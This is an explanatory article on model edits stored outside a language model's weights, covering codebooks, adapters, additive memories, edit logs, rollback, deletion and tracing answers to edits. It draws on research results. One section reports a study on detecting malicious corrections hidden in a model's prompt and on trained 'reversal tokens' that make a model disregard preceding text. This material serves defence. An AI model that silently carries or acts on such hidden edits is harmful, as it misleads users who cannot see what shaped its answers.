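# Inspecting, tracing and undoing edits stored outside a language model's weights

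## What an edit outside the weights is, and what it means to undo one

A large language model produces text by passing a question through many layers of arithmetic. The model's weights are the billions of numbers used in that arithmetic, arranged in matrices and fixed once training ends. Anything the model can state without looking it up comes from the weights, so its facts are as old as its training text. For example, a model might answer "Lind" when asked who governs a country's central bank, even though Lind has since retired and Okafor holds the post. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2025) uses a change of national leader as an example of why models need updating. It also explains that retraining is a poor remedy because it takes a great deal of computing, data and skilled labour, and can make the model worse at other things.

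Model editing takes less computation than retraining. An edit is a deliberate change to a model's answer on one matter, such as from "Lind" to "Okafor", and the base model is the model before any edit. Editing methods are of two kinds, which *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) calls parameter-modifying and parameter-preserving. A weight edit changes the numbers in the model's own matrices. An external edit leaves those numbers unchanged and puts the correction in a separate edit store, which the system checks when it receives a question. Checking the store slows the model down somewhat, and stores tend to work less well as edits accumulate. However, external edits disturb unrelated answers less than weight edits do, and they are supposed to make corrections reversible.

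### What a weight edit does to a matrix

Consider one matrix, W, somewhere in the middle of the model. It receives a vector k, which stands for the subject of the question (the governorship of the central bank), and returns a vector from which later layers build the answer. Call the present output v_old, the one that leads to "Lind", and the desired output v_new. A weight edit replaces W with W + ΔW. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) gives the simplest version of the update:

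ΔW = (v_new − v_old) kᵀ / ‖k‖²

Multiplying ΔW by k gives exactly v_new − v_old, so the edited matrix returns v_new for this question. For any other input x, the output changes by (v_new − v_old)(k·x)/‖k‖², which is zero only when x is perpendicular to k. Because ΔW is a column multiplied by a row, it usually changes every number in the matrix slightly.

The next edit is added to the same matrix: W_n = W_(n−1) + ΔW_n. After a thousand edits the matrix is no bigger than before, and no separate part of it holds the Okafor edit. Keeping a copy of each update helps, and *OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) does this so that an unwanted update can be subtracted later. But v_old for each new edit is read from the matrix as the earlier edits left it. Later updates therefore depend on the Okafor edit wherever their vectors overlap with its k, so subtracting the Okafor update alone does not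 generally give the matrix that would exist if nobody had made that edit.

Experiments on edited models show the same crowding. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, found that early edits changed a varied set of coordinates, while later ones kept changing the same compact subset. MEMIT, a widely used weight editor, spreads its changes over five matrices, and *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reapplied those changes in different combinations. A side effect measured 0.38 with all five changes applied together, but the effects of applying each change alone added up to only about 0.03, so a layer-by-layer search for the cause would have found almost nothing.

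### Four kinds of edit store

An edit store consists of entries, each of which the system can address separately. What an entry is depends on the kind of store.

The simplest kind is a retrieval store, a collection of sentences or short passages such as "The governor of the central bank is Okafor." When a question comes in, a search program picks the records that look relevant and adds them to the prompt. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) defines in-context editing this way, as a frozen model plus a retriever that adds written examples to the prompt.

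A codebook works inside the model, at one chosen layer. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known one, GRACE. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the vector that reached the layer when the model got the question wrong. The value is a vector that a short round of training adjusts until it leads to the right answer. The radius sets how close a new question's vector must be to the key to count as a match. For each question, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the question's vector falls within that key's radius, the value replaces the layer's normal output; otherwise the layer computes its output as usual.

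Other systems store small adapters and select them by key. A LoRA adapter, a common type, is a pair of thin matrices, A and B. During a query, the layer adds their product BA to its own weights W₀, which changes its output from W₀x to W₀x + BAx. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) presents SoLA, which gives each edit its own adapter and freezes both the adapter and its key after training. In these systems, an entry is an adapter together with the key or keys that switch it on.

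The remaining kind, additive memory, holds everything in a single matrix:

C = Σ βᵢ kᵢ vᵢᵀ

An entry is one term of this sum and consists of a key kᵢ, a value vᵢ and a coefficient βᵢ that sets the entry's strength. A query vector s retrieves Cᵀs = Σ βᵢ(s·kᵢ)vᵢ, so each value counts in proportion to how well its key matches the query. *TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) builds such a memory and feeds its output into a frozen language model.

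The formula resembles the one for weight edits, since both are sums of columns multiplied by rows. Two differences matter for undoing an edit. First, the system computes each new term without reading C, so terms do not build on one another as successive weight updates do. Second, a registry beside the matrix records every kᵢ, vᵢ and βᵢ. Without the registry, C would be as opaque as an edited weight matrix, because the individual terms can't be recovered from their sum.

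An entry may hold one edit, several edits, or part of one. GRACE merges neighbouring edits that share an answer, and Hartvigsen and colleagues stored 1,000 edits to a question-answering model in 137 keys. Rizwan and colleagues used 1,682 entries for 300 edits when they ran GRACE on a dataset with more varied facts, because the codebook needed several phrasings of each edit.

### Listing, attribution and rollback

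Once the Okafor correction is in a store, the people running the model may want to do three things with it.

They may want to list it, along with every other edit now in force. They can read text records directly, but a codebook key is a row of several hundred numbers or more, which a reader can't interpret without an edit log that records who made each edit, why, and what it replaced.

Attribution means establishing which stored edit, if any, caused a given answer. A model may answer "Okafor" because an entry matched, because the user mentioned the name two messages earlier, or because the training text had already reported the appointment. Finding a relevant entry in the store does not show which of these caused the answer.

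Rollback means removing an edit so that the model behaves as if nobody had made it. The result should match a model with all the other edits, which is often not the base model. If Okafor resigns and a further edit names Mensah, rolling back the Mensah edit should restore "Okafor". This works only if the Okafor entry still exists or can be rebuilt from the log.

### When a deletion counts as clean

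Suppose the Okafor edit was a mistake. An employee entered it a week before the announcement, the appointment fell through, and the name was confidential. An operator deletes the entry. Whether that is enough depends on what the operator was trying to achieve. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for removing information from models, treats deleting a record, suppressing an answer and ending the record's influence as "distinct outcomes", each of which needs its own evidence. For external edits, it is useful to distinguish three standards.

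One definition of undoing an edit is that removing it restores the edit store exactly to its earlier state. Abdulla and colleagues use this definition to compare editing methods. By their account, GRACE, ordinary document retrieval and several text-based editors satisfy it by construction, while the weight editors ROME and MEMIT do not. WISE keeps its edits in a side memory but also fails, because it trains that memory by optimisation and merges the pieces. Edits stored outside the original weights must therefore also stay separable to meet this definition. Abdulla and colleagues compare only the methods' designs and say they make no claim about performance.

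Another standard is that the model's answers return to what they were before the edit. The model should say "Lind" again, including when the question is reworded or when it is asked a connected question, such as whose signature belongs on the banknotes. Connected questions are easy to miss. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem when an edit is first made. A model edited to name Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump as US president might still name Melania Trump as First Lady. The strictest form of the standard applies to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks and keep notes as they go. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent's future behaviour to match that of a twin that never saw the item in question.

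The most demanding standard is that nobody can recover the information. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) imagine an attacker who, after the deletion, obtains everything the system ever stored, including backups, and its current encryption keys. The deletion succeeds only if this attacker learns nothing about the deleted item or about any text the model wrote from it.

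An answer depends on the weights, the store and the prompt, plus some chance if the system samples its words at random. With the weights frozen, restoring the store is therefore sure to restore the model's earlier behavior only if the prompt is also the same, and text written while the edit was live can later enter the prompt. Suppose the model serves as an assistant that keeps notes, and during the edit it wrote a summary of the week's work containing the phrase "rate decision under Governor Okafor". That summary is a derived record, a text the model wrote using earlier records, and it sits outside the edit store. The operator deletes the edit's entry and confirms that the store is identical, byte for byte, to last week's copy. The assistant still answers "Okafor" the next morning because the system has loaded the summary into the prompt.

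In tests of this kind of failure, Yao and colleagues found that their agents revealed the item just as often after the stored record was deleted as when nothing was done. The rate was between 0.86 and 1.00, depending on the test suite. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, accordingly calls deletion in such systems "a retrieval edit, not an erasure".

If the operator finds the summary and deletes that too, the assistant answers "Lind" however anyone asks. But the deleted name is still in last night's backup, and perhaps in parts of the database file that the software has marked as free but not yet overwritten. Ameur and colleagues planted secrets in long conversations, had a language model write an agent's memory from them, and then deleted the secrets in the ordinary way. An attacker with access to every file recovered 70 of the 71 secrets. These were private details, not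 corrections to a model's facts, but a retrieval store holds its edits as the same kind of text record, so there is little reason to expect deletion to work better there.

Undoing an edit stored in an adapter can also leave the adapter in place. Luo and colleagues undo an edit by removing its key, so the system no longer selects the adapter and the base model's answer returns. The adapter's weights still encode the correction.

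Deleting an entry from any store leaves behind information held elsewhere. Ameur and colleagues list what the model's weights already contain, what is repeated in other records, and what someone copied out of the system before the request. If the training text had included a rumour about Okafor, deleting the entry would not remove the rumour from the weights.

The old answer, "Lind", was still in the weights after the edit. The external edit covered it without removing it, so a rollback can bring it back without retraining. For the same reason, an external edit cannot make a model forget something. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates removing information from suppressing outputs. In a position paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) propose reserving it for methods that leave a model (approximately) indistinguishable from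 one retrained without the data. They class interventions that leave the weights unchanged as external filters. The old answer can also surface without a rollback. In TANSAR, if the memory is not used for a query, the frozen model answers by itself, possibly with the stale fact.

### The claim that external edits are easy to undo

The argument that external storage makes edits reversible goes back to the GRACE paper. Hartvigsen and colleagues write that a codebook can be detached from the model and inspected, so "edits can easily be undone without impacting the model". They write that changing the weights directly makes it hard to trace which edits someone has made and to understand their effects, and they present codebooks as a promising way around that problem.

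*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) still gives better traceability as the purpose of storing new knowledge outside the model. Luo and colleagues describe SoLA as the first editor in the literature with reversible rollback, but that is hard to reconcile with what the GRACE paper had already said, or with OneEdit, which subtracts saved updates.

As a demonstration, Hartvigsen and colleagues made 1,000 edits to a small question-answering model and, after each one, recorded which held-out questions fell within the radius of which key. This is decent evidence that people can inspect a codebook and see what its entries cover. But the researchers did not delete an entry and ask the questions again, so the experiment did not test whether an edit can be undone "easily". It is also somewhat unclear what one would delete, because the average entry in the codebook with 137 keys held more than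 seven edits.

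## Recording edits and listing what the store holds

To undo an edit, an operator needs to know which entries the edit wrote and what the store contained beforehand. The store often lacks that information, so the edit log has to record it.

### What a log record contains

Suppose an employee named Reyes enters the Okafor correction on 3 March, a week before the expected announcement. The store is a codebook of GRACE's type, and it already has an entry that corrects the name of the deputy governor. A record that would let someone find and undo the edit later might look like this:

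| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | E-0412 |
| Author | Reyes, data desk |
| Reason | Governor Lind is retiring |
| Source | Draft press release of 2 March |
| Time | 3 March, 10:14 |
| Entry written | Entry 88: key (the vector for "Who governs the central bank?"), value (a vector trained to produce "Okafor"), radius 0.6 |
| Previous state of changed entries | Entry 31 (deputy governor): radius was 1.0, now 0.6 |
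| Supersedes | No earlier edit; the base model answered "Lind" |

The log records each edit's author, reason and source, so when the appointment falls through, an operator can search it for every edit that relied on the draft press release, including any that Reyes made about the governor's signature on banknotes.

The field for changed entries is easy to leave out because it concerns an entry Reyes never meant to change. When a new key lies close to an existing key with a different answer, GRACE sets both radii to half the distance between them. Both entries here would have had a radius of 1.0, but their keys are only 1.2 apart, so GRACE gives each a radius of 0.6. If the operator later only deletes entry 88, entry 31 keeps its smaller radius. Before entry 88 was added, a rewording of the deputy governor question at a distance of 0.8 from entry 31's key got the corrected answer, but it now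 gets the base model's answer. The operator can use the record to set the radius back to 1.0, provided no later edit has changed entry 31 again.

The last field links edits into a chain. If Okafor takes office, later resigns, and edit E-0977 names Mensah, the new record should list E-0412 as the edit it supersedes. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes P-Mem, an agent memory built around such links. Each version of a fact in P-Mem has a status and a period of validity, and it points to both the observation that supports it and the version it replaced. The status distinguishes values that have gone out of date ("superseded") from those that were wrong ("contradicted") or withdrawn ("revoked"). The distinction affects later answers. "Okafor" is still the right answer to who governed the bank in April if Okafor served until June, but not if the appointment never happened.

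P-Mem relies on a language model to identify which earlier record a new one replaces, and in ordinary conversation the model often fails. A fairly large model extracted 20,141 facts from long chat histories and filed them under 18,050 headings, so hardly any fact was linked to the one it replaced, and old values stayed active under slightly different names. Someone making a deliberate edit can avoid this problem by choosing the old edit from a list.

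### Overwriting old versions or keeping them

When Mensah replaces Okafor, the system can overwrite the old entry with "Mensah", or add a new entry and mark the old one as superseded. Overwriting keeps the store small and leaves only one answer to find. But if the Mensah edit turns out to be wrong, the store no longer holds the old entry for the operator to restore.

Qin and Lu measured the difference in 140 cases built from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In each case, the store received an object's location and then an erroneous update with a different one. A retraction followed, either immediately or after 32 unrelated events, identifying the second location as a mistake without repeating the first. The researchers then asked where the object was. When P-Mem kept replaced values, it recovered the original location in 100% of the cases where it had accepted the error.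 With retention switched off and everything else the same, it recovered none.

The zero follows from the test's design, since the original location appeared nowhere else. The 100% is more informative because the system had to match each retraction to the right record, though template sentences made this easier than it would be in conversation.

A plain text store that kept every sentence and gave the model the ten most similar to the question also did well. The model recovered the original location in 97.9% of cases when the retraction came immediately, and in 92.0% when it came after 32 other events. The old location was still in the store every time, but the model had to work out from separate sentences which statement had replaced which.

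Graphiti, a memory that stores facts as a graph and marks replaced ones as invalid, kept the original location in every case but never restored it. It stored the retraction as one more fact, and it has no operation that makes an invalid fact valid again. Rollback therefore requires software to keep old versions, record which version an edit replaced, and be able to reinstate that version. P-Mem does this by following the "supersedes" link back to the most recent predecessor, and two retractions in a row take it back two versions.

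### Keeping old versions out of retrieval

Old versions cause errors if the system can still retrieve them as answers. Abdulla and colleagues tested this on an artificial graph of about 3,000 facts, 450 of which they edited. They asked 450 questions that each took two to four facts to answer. Finding the birthplace of the central bank's governor, for instance, would take two: who the governor is and where that person was born. The memories they tested included a modern Hopfield memory, which returns a blend of its stored values, weighted by how closely each key matches the question.

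When the old facts stayed in this memory beside the new ones, 22 to 24% of all answers relied on a fact that an edit had replaced, as did over half of the answers to questions that involved an edited fact. Making the memory favour the closest match more strongly hardly helped, because the old and new versions of a fact have nearly identical keys. For example, "the governor of the central bank" leads to both Lind and Okafor. When the researchers removed the old facts, the contradictions fell to zero and every answer was correct.

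TANSAR, the additive memory that Abdulla and colleagues propose, gets almost the same result without deleting anything. Each edit adds a rule that bars the replaced fact from use. TANSAR contradicted its edits in 0.5% of answers with these rules and in 25.1% without them. The remaining 0.5% came from questions that TANSAR declined to answer and passed to a lookup in the unedited graph, which held only the old facts. This lookup stood in for the base model, and the experiment used no language model. The experiment shows that near-identical keys cause the problem, but not how often a deployed assistant would repeat an old fact.

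Qin and Lu found a similar problem with a real language model, Qwen3-4B. They moved an object one or more times, mixed reports of these moves with reports about four other objects, and gave the model the ten sentences most similar to the question. The model always named the current location after one move, but it was right 72.9% of the time after two moves, 42.9% after four, and 25.0% after eight. It could not tell from the sentences which move came last. When the researchers showed it only the target object's history, in order, it was right at least 94% of the time. With P-Mem, which gives the model only the current value, it was right 100% of the time for every number of moves.

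Another option is to keep the old records searchable and number them in order of arrival. This raised accuracy after eight moves from 25.0% to 64.3%. In another test, the store received a stream of 455 facts in which later ones overrode earlier ones. Numbering worked nearly as well as P-Mem on questions that needed a single fact (94% against 95%), but much worse on questions that linked several facts (14% against 41%). With numbering, the model has to pick the current version of each fact it links, so its errors accumulate.

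The evidence favours keeping one current version of each fact in the live store and old versions in a history table that retrieval never searches. However, if an edit contained something confidential, the text remains in the history table after the operator deletes the entry.

### Two logs built for rollback

To replace "Lind" with "Okafor", TANSAR adds a term to the matrix and records it in the registry. It also adds the key to a search index, links the new fact to related facts in a graph, and writes the rule that bars the Lind fact. Abdulla and colleagues treat these changes as one transaction and log the rules it added. Deleting the edit subtracts the term, removes the new fact from the registry, index and graph, and withdraws the logged rules, so the Lind fact becomes usable again.

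The record-keeping takes little time. In a memory of 20,000 facts, an edit took a median of 13.6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the matrix update took 13.4 of those. A deletion took 16.3 milliseconds.

According to the paper, deletion restores the matrix, registry, graph and rules together to their exact state before the edit. That is right for the latest edit to a fact, but deleting an edit in the middle of a chain is harder. Suppose the memory lists Lind as the governor, Okafor replaces Lind, and Mensah then replaces Okafor. Deleting the Okafor edit withdraws the rule against Lind. The Mensah edit added a rule only against Okafor, so "Lind" and "Mensah" are now both available as the governor's name. To prevent this, the system would have to use the chain of superseded edits to transfer the rule against Lind to the Mensah edit when it deletes the Okafor edit.

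*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's entire memory at every write instead of tracking individual changes. Each write adds an event to a permanent log, stores a snapshot of the memory, and attaches a short description of what changed and when. To roll back, the system loads an earlier snapshot, makes it the current version and drops all the later ones.

Restoring a snapshot reverses side effects, such as the change to the deputy governor's radius, even if no one knows about them. But it also removes every good edit made since the snapshot. If Reyes enters the Okafor correction on Monday and someone notices the mistake on Friday, going back to Monday's snapshot loses the whole week's corrections. ChronoMem can't remove the one edit and keep the others because it supports only a single line of versions. It also updates any separate search index after restoring the memory,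 on a best-effort basis, so retrieval could still find dropped records if the update fails.

ChronoMem also accepts requests in ordinary language, such as "undo the update about the Paris trip", and searches the descriptions for the version the user means. Su and colleagues tested this on two collections of long conversations, using requests that contained no version numbers, dates or session numbers. The system's first choice was the right version for 20.5% of requests on LoCoMo. For MemoryAgentBench, the results table gives 33.4%, but the paper's text gives 39.4%. The right version was among the system's top five candidates for only 38.9% of the LoCoMo requests. Restoring a version by its number involves no guessing, which is a good reason to give every edit an identifier and to use it in rollback requests.

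The same experiments tested whether a model can ignore later records when told to. Three small models received the full history and an instruction to answer as if the later part had never happened. On LoCoMo, their F1 scores, which here measure overlap with the correct answer, were between 13.5% and 20.6%, compared with 31.3% to 38.5% after ChronoMem had restored a snapshot. Some of the difference may come from the length of the full history, but the result gives little reason to rely on instructions to keep old versions out of answers.

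### What a reader can learn from each kind of store

A text record shows what the edit says but not which questions will retrieve it, since that depends on the search program.

A codebook is much harder to read. The numbers in a GRACE value start out random, and after training they have no meaning apart from the model's later layers, so an operator has to insert the value and run the rest of the model to see what it produces. According to Hartvigsen and colleagues, a new entry also stores the intended answer as a label. An operator may find the word "Okafor" beside the vector, but the label gives only the answer that training aimed for. The key is also a vector, and the question it came from is lost unless the log records it. Adapters are just as hard to read, since their matrices do nothing until the model runs with them.

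Rizwan and colleagues made the values readable in their codebook editor, PENME. Each value is the corrected answer as ordinary text, stored with a matching threshold. When a question matches, PENME returns the text and stops the model early. The stored text is easy to inspect, but a fixed string suits short factual answers better than long ones. For longer text, the researchers put the stored answer into the prompt and let the model write the response.

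The values in TANSAR's additive memory are partly readable. Each is the vector the model uses to output the first token (a word or part of a word) of the new answer. A reader could match the vector to its token but might learn only that the answer begins with "Oka". More helpfully, the system also links each fact to a written subject, relation and object. It assigns these labels by exact text matching, so it treats "the central bank" and a nickname for the bank as different things.

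Inspecting an entry means finding out both what it produces and which questions trigger it. To find the triggering questions, Hartvigsen and colleagues matched held-out questions to keys in GRACE after each edit. They ran this experiment on T5, a small question-answering model, with five different starting radii.

With the smallest starting radius, 0.1, the codebook grew to 547 entries, and 60% of the held-out questions eventually fell within some key's radius. Larger radii gave smaller codebooks in which each key captured more questions, sometimes too many. The model generally answered questions within a key's radius correctly. The number of captured questions stabilized for some keys but kept changing for others as more edits arrived.

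An operator can use this kind of map to see what an entry does without interpreting its vectors. But the map covers only the questions the researchers tried, and it can go out of date when a later edit shrinks an existing radius or places a new key closer to some of those questions.

### Why a list of entries is not a list of edits

In the main GRACE experiments, the 1,000 edits stored in 137 keys came from 200 questions, each phrased five ways, so most of the sharing was between rewordings of the same question. That is about 1.5 questions per key, so some keys still served more than one fact. On a larger model, GPT2-XL, GRACE used 1,341 keys for 1,392 edits. Each edit replaced a false sentence in a biography with the matching sentence from Wikipedia. Almost every answer was different, so GRACE could merge few edits.

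Merging can leave an edit off the list. Suppose Reyes also enters "Okafor" as the answer to "Who chairs the rate-setting committee?" If the vector for this question lies near the governor key, GRACE widens that key's radius instead of creating a new entry, and the committee edit is stored only as the extra width. Nobody reading the codebook would find it, and deleting the governor entry would undo both edits.

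One edit can also take up several entries. Rizwan and colleagues needed 1,682 entries for 300 edits, an average of between five and six per edit. On the kind of questions that Hartvigsen and colleagues had used, they needed 658 entries for 1,000 edits, nearly five times the original 137. The number of entries therefore depends heavily on the data and settings, and is a poor measure of how many edits someone has made.

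The store can also lose entries without anyone deleting them. Rizwan and colleagues examined MELO, which selects adapters using the same kind of matching as GRACE, and counted the keys lost as radii shrank to make room for new ones. After 50 edits, 24 keys had been lost. After 300 edits, 301 had been lost, 1,554 entries remained, and MELO had reduced the radius of 268 entries. A log of all the edits would therefore have included some that were no longer in force.

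PENME keeps exactly one entry per edit, and Rizwan and colleagues say one reason for this design is that it makes edits easier to remove. For the other codebooks, the log has to record which entries each edit created or changed, and someone has to compare the log with the store from time to time.

### Detecting an edit without access to the store

People who use a model through a company's service usually see neither the store nor the log. The service may add a correction to the prompt before the model reads it, and the user sees only the answer. The correction could be malicious. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, studied whether an outsider can detect and cancel such an edit.

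Their detector uses the probabilities of the model's ten most likely next tokens, which some commercial services reveal. Earlier work had found that weight edits make a model more certain of its answers, and the researchers expected edits in the prompt to do the same. They ran each of 2,000 questions twice, once alone and once after a hidden passage that gave the model a false answer, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They trained a simple statistical classifier on half of the results and tested it on the other half. Its F1 score, which combines the share of edits caught with the share of alarms that were right, was 86% for GPT2-XL and 83% for both GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B.

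These scores are less useful in practice than they look, because half of the test questions had edits. On Llama, the detector caught 86% of the edited answers but also flagged about 21% of the unedited ones. If only one answer in a hundred depended on a hidden edit, about 24 out of every 25 alarms would be false.

The comparison is also weak because the edited prompts averaged about 877 tokens, while the unedited ones averaged about eight and had no added text. The classifier may have learned to recognise any long, helpful passage before a question. A service that looks up accurate documents for its users might trigger it just as often, but Youssef and colleagues did not include that case. The detector also cannot identify what an edit contains, so an outsider cannot use it to list the edits.

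The same researchers also tried to cancel the hidden edit. They had noticed that the original answer usually remained among the model's likelier options: in GPT-J, more than 60% of the original answers were still in the top ten after the edit. Their method places a "reversal token" between the hidden passage and the question, to make the model disregard what came before. In the main version, the token is not a real word but a vector that training adjusts while the model's weights stay frozen. The training minimises

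L = KL(P_r ‖ P_o) + KL(P_n ‖ P_o)

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. P_o is the model's output for the question alone, P_r is its output with the hidden passage and the reversal token, and P_n is its output with the token but no passage. The first term pushes the model back towards its original answer, and the second penalises changes to its answers to unedited questions.

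Without a reversal token, the models gave their original answers to edited prompts about 2% of the time or less. With trained tokens, GPT-J averaged about 81% and Llama 84%. GPT2-XL averaged 67%, and its results varied widely between training runs. The scoring compared only the first token of each answer. The reversal tokens also changed 9% to 16% of answers to questions with no hidden edit, so the researchers suggest using them only after the detector flags an edit.

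A user of a commercial service could not easily apply this method, because training the token and adding it to the vocabulary require access to the model's internals. The researchers also looked for ordinary tokens that a user could type. On the two older models, the marker for the start of a text sometimes worked, and the best results were 79% and 73%. On Llama, no ordinary token restored even 1% of the answers. All the experiments used a single dataset of false facts.

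Even when the method works, it does not roll back the edit, which stays in the store and affects the next question that arrives without the token. The model also returns to the answer it learned in training, not the one it gave before the latest edit. If the hidden text correctly stated that Mensah had succeeded Okafor, a successful reversal would bring back "Lind".

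## Tracing an answer to the edit that caused it

Suppose a user asks the assistant who governs the central prison, and it answers "Okafor". An operator wants to know whether an edit caused the answer, and which one. The difficulty depends mostly on how many stored entries can affect one answer. Only one can in a codebook like GRACE, while every entry in an additive memory contributes a little. With a retrieval store, the model reads several records at once, and nobody can directly observe which of them it used.

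### Firing logs in a codebook

GRACE checks only the key nearest to the question and uses its entry if the question falls within that key's radius. No other entry has any effect, even if a more distant key has a radius large enough to cover the question.

A useful log records the nearest key, its distance from the query, its radius at the time, and whether the entry fired. GRACE already computes all of this, so logging it adds very little computation.

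Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that vectors have only two numbers. Entry 88, the Okafor edit, has the key (2.0, 1.0) and a radius of 0.6. The prison question has the vector (1.7, 0.6), so its distance from the key is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.50. The log for three questions might look like this:

| Question | Vector | Nearest key | Distance | Radius | Fired | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
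| Who is the governor of the central bank? | (1.8, 1.3) | Entry 88 | 0.36 | 0.6 | Yes | Okafor (correct) |
| Who governs the central prison? | (1.7, 0.6) | Entry 88 | 0.50 | 0.6 | Yes | Okafor (misfire) |
| The central bank is run by whom? | (2.0, 1.9) | Entry 88 | 0.90 | 0.6 | No | Lind (missed) |

The second row explains the prison answer. The third row is also useful, because an entry that did not fire cannot have caused the answer. If the assistant had answered "Okafor" there, the operator could rule out the codebook and look at the prompt or the training text.

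Reducing the radius to 0.45 would stop the misfire and keep the first answer, but no radius can include the reworded bank question at 0.90 and exclude the prison question at 0.50. Rizwan and colleagues found that this pattern is common, because the vectors reflect wording as well as meaning. For the edit "The twin city of Pittsburgh is", the unrelated prompt "The twin city of Portsmouth is" was often nearer to the edit than the paraphrase "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" was. At the second layer, the unrelated prompt was nearer than the paraphrase in 46% of cases for T5-small, 11% for Llama-2-7b and 10% for GPT2-XL.

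Codebook editors therefore have to trade misfires against missed rewordings. After 2,000 edits to Llama-2-7b, GRACE left the answers to 99.7% of similar but unrelated prompts unchanged, but its edits worked on only 0.2% of paraphrases. On GPT2-XL, MELO handled every paraphrase but also changed the answers to nearly every unrelated question. PENME, built by the researchers who ran these tests, trains a small network to move paraphrases closer to the edit and unrelated prompts further away. On Llama-2-7b, its edits worked on 90.6% of paraphrases but still changed the answers to about 13% of the unrelated prompts. Those prompts were chosen to resemble the edits, so ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer misfires, but an operator should still expect some.

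A firing log identifies an entry, which may hold more than one edit. Suppose Reyes's committee edit had widened entry 88's radius from 0.6 to 1.6. A question at distance 1.2 would then get "Okafor" only because of the committee edit, but the log would show only that entry 88 fired. If the edit log kept the radius from before the merge, the operator can trace the answer to the committee edit by comparing the question's distance with that radius.

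An entry that fired may not have changed the answer, because the base model might have answered "Okafor" anyway. The operator can check by switching off the codebook and asking again.

### Contributions in an additive memory

In an additive memory, several edits can affect one answer, but their effects can be calculated separately. A query vector q retrieves a sum with one term per entry, and entry i contributes cᵢ = βᵢ(qᵀkᵢ)vᵢ. Subtracting entry i from the matrix would remove exactly this vector from the result and leave the other terms unchanged, but it would also remove a small contribution from the results for questions about neighbouring entries.

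Abdulla and colleagues summarise the contributions in a transparency index, the length of the largest contribution divided by the sum of all the lengths:

T = max ‖cᵢ‖ / Σ ‖cᵢ‖

If every value has length one and every β is 1, the length of a contribution is the absolute value of qᵀkᵢ. Suppose a question about the governor has a similarity of 0.9 to the Okafor key, 0.3 to the deputy governor's, 0.2 to the banknote edit's and 0.1 to a finance ministry edit's. The index is 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. An index near 1 means one entry dominates, and the lowest possible value for n entries is 1/n.

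The index ignores the direction of the values, so it can be misleading. If two entries contribute equally and both lead to "Okafor", the index is 0.5, the same as if they led to different names.

A bigger problem appears in large stores. Suppose a memory holds 10,000 entries whose keys all have a similarity of 0.04 to one another, and the query exactly matches one key. That entry contributes 1, and the other 9,999 contribute 0.04 each, or about 400 in total. The index is therefore

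T = 1 / (1 + 9,999 × 0.04) ≈ 1/401

The matching entry still contributes 25 times more than any other, so the operator can identify it, but the index is so low that it looks as if nothing matched. The small contributions also affect the answers. In the test with multi-step questions described earlier, reading the full matrix of about 3,450 facts gave the right answer only 1.3% of the time.

Abdulla and colleagues make two changes to TANSAR to address this. They compute the index only over a candidate set, such as the 32 entries whose keys best match the query. They also centre the keys by subtracting the average of the stored sentence vectors, which removes the component that all sentences share. They tested both changes on 4,096 artificial keys with 1,024 numbers each:

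| Type of key | Stored query, whole memory | Stored query, top 32 | New query, top 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, unrelated | 0.010 | 0.258 | 0.040 |
| Grouped by topic | 0.005 | 0.083 | 0.034 |
| Grouped by topic, then centred | 0.008 | 0.090 | 0.035 |

Most of the improvement came from the candidate set. Centring raised the index for stored queries only from 0.083 to 0.090, though it cut the average squared interference from other entries by about 40%. With 32 candidates the lowest possible index is 0.031, so the split across candidates was nearly even for new queries. Stored queries and paraphrases scored above every new query, so the index could show whether the memory held a relevant fact.

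Even so, an index of 0.09 is low for an exact match. The other 31 candidates must have averaged a similarity of about 0.33 to the query, which makes sense because the system chose them for being similar. The index is therefore more useful for deciding whether to trust the memory than for estimating what share of an answer one edit caused.

The perfect separation is also partly due to the test, which made each "paraphrase" by adding random noise to a stored key. A harder version mixed questions about facts that were not stored with paraphrases that drifted towards another fact on the same topic. Using the memory for every query would have given a wrong answer 66% of the time. With a threshold of 0.07, set on a separate sample, the memory made no errors on the queries it accepted. But it accepted only 16.8% of all queries, about half of those it would have answered correctly. The threshold's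 guarantee also covers only queries like those used to set it.

None of these tests used a language model. In a real system, the decomposition would be exact for the vector that TANSAR adds to the model but not for the words that follow, because later layers also shape the answer. At each token of the answer, TANSAR logs the index, the largest contributor and whether it added anything to the model's computation.

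Softmax retrieval, which the Hopfield memory described earlier uses, also gives each entry a share of the result, but the shares depend on one another:

pᵢ = exp(a qᵀkᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(a qᵀkⱼ)

Here *a* controls how strongly the memory favours the closest match. Suppose the Okafor entry has a weight of 0.6, an old Lind entry 0.3 and an unrelated entry 0.1. If the operator removes the Okafor entry, the other weights rise to 0.75 and 0.25, because the weights must add up to 1. Removing or adding an entry therefore changes the weight of every other entry.

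This complicates attribution, but softmax retrieval was far more accurate than reading the full matrix. At all but the weakest setting, it answered 76% to 78% of questions correctly with the outdated facts still stored, and made no errors once they were gone. Abdulla and colleagues so do not claim that TANSAR retrieves better, and they suggest combining softmax retrieval with TANSAR's record-keeping.

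### Retrieved, cited and caused

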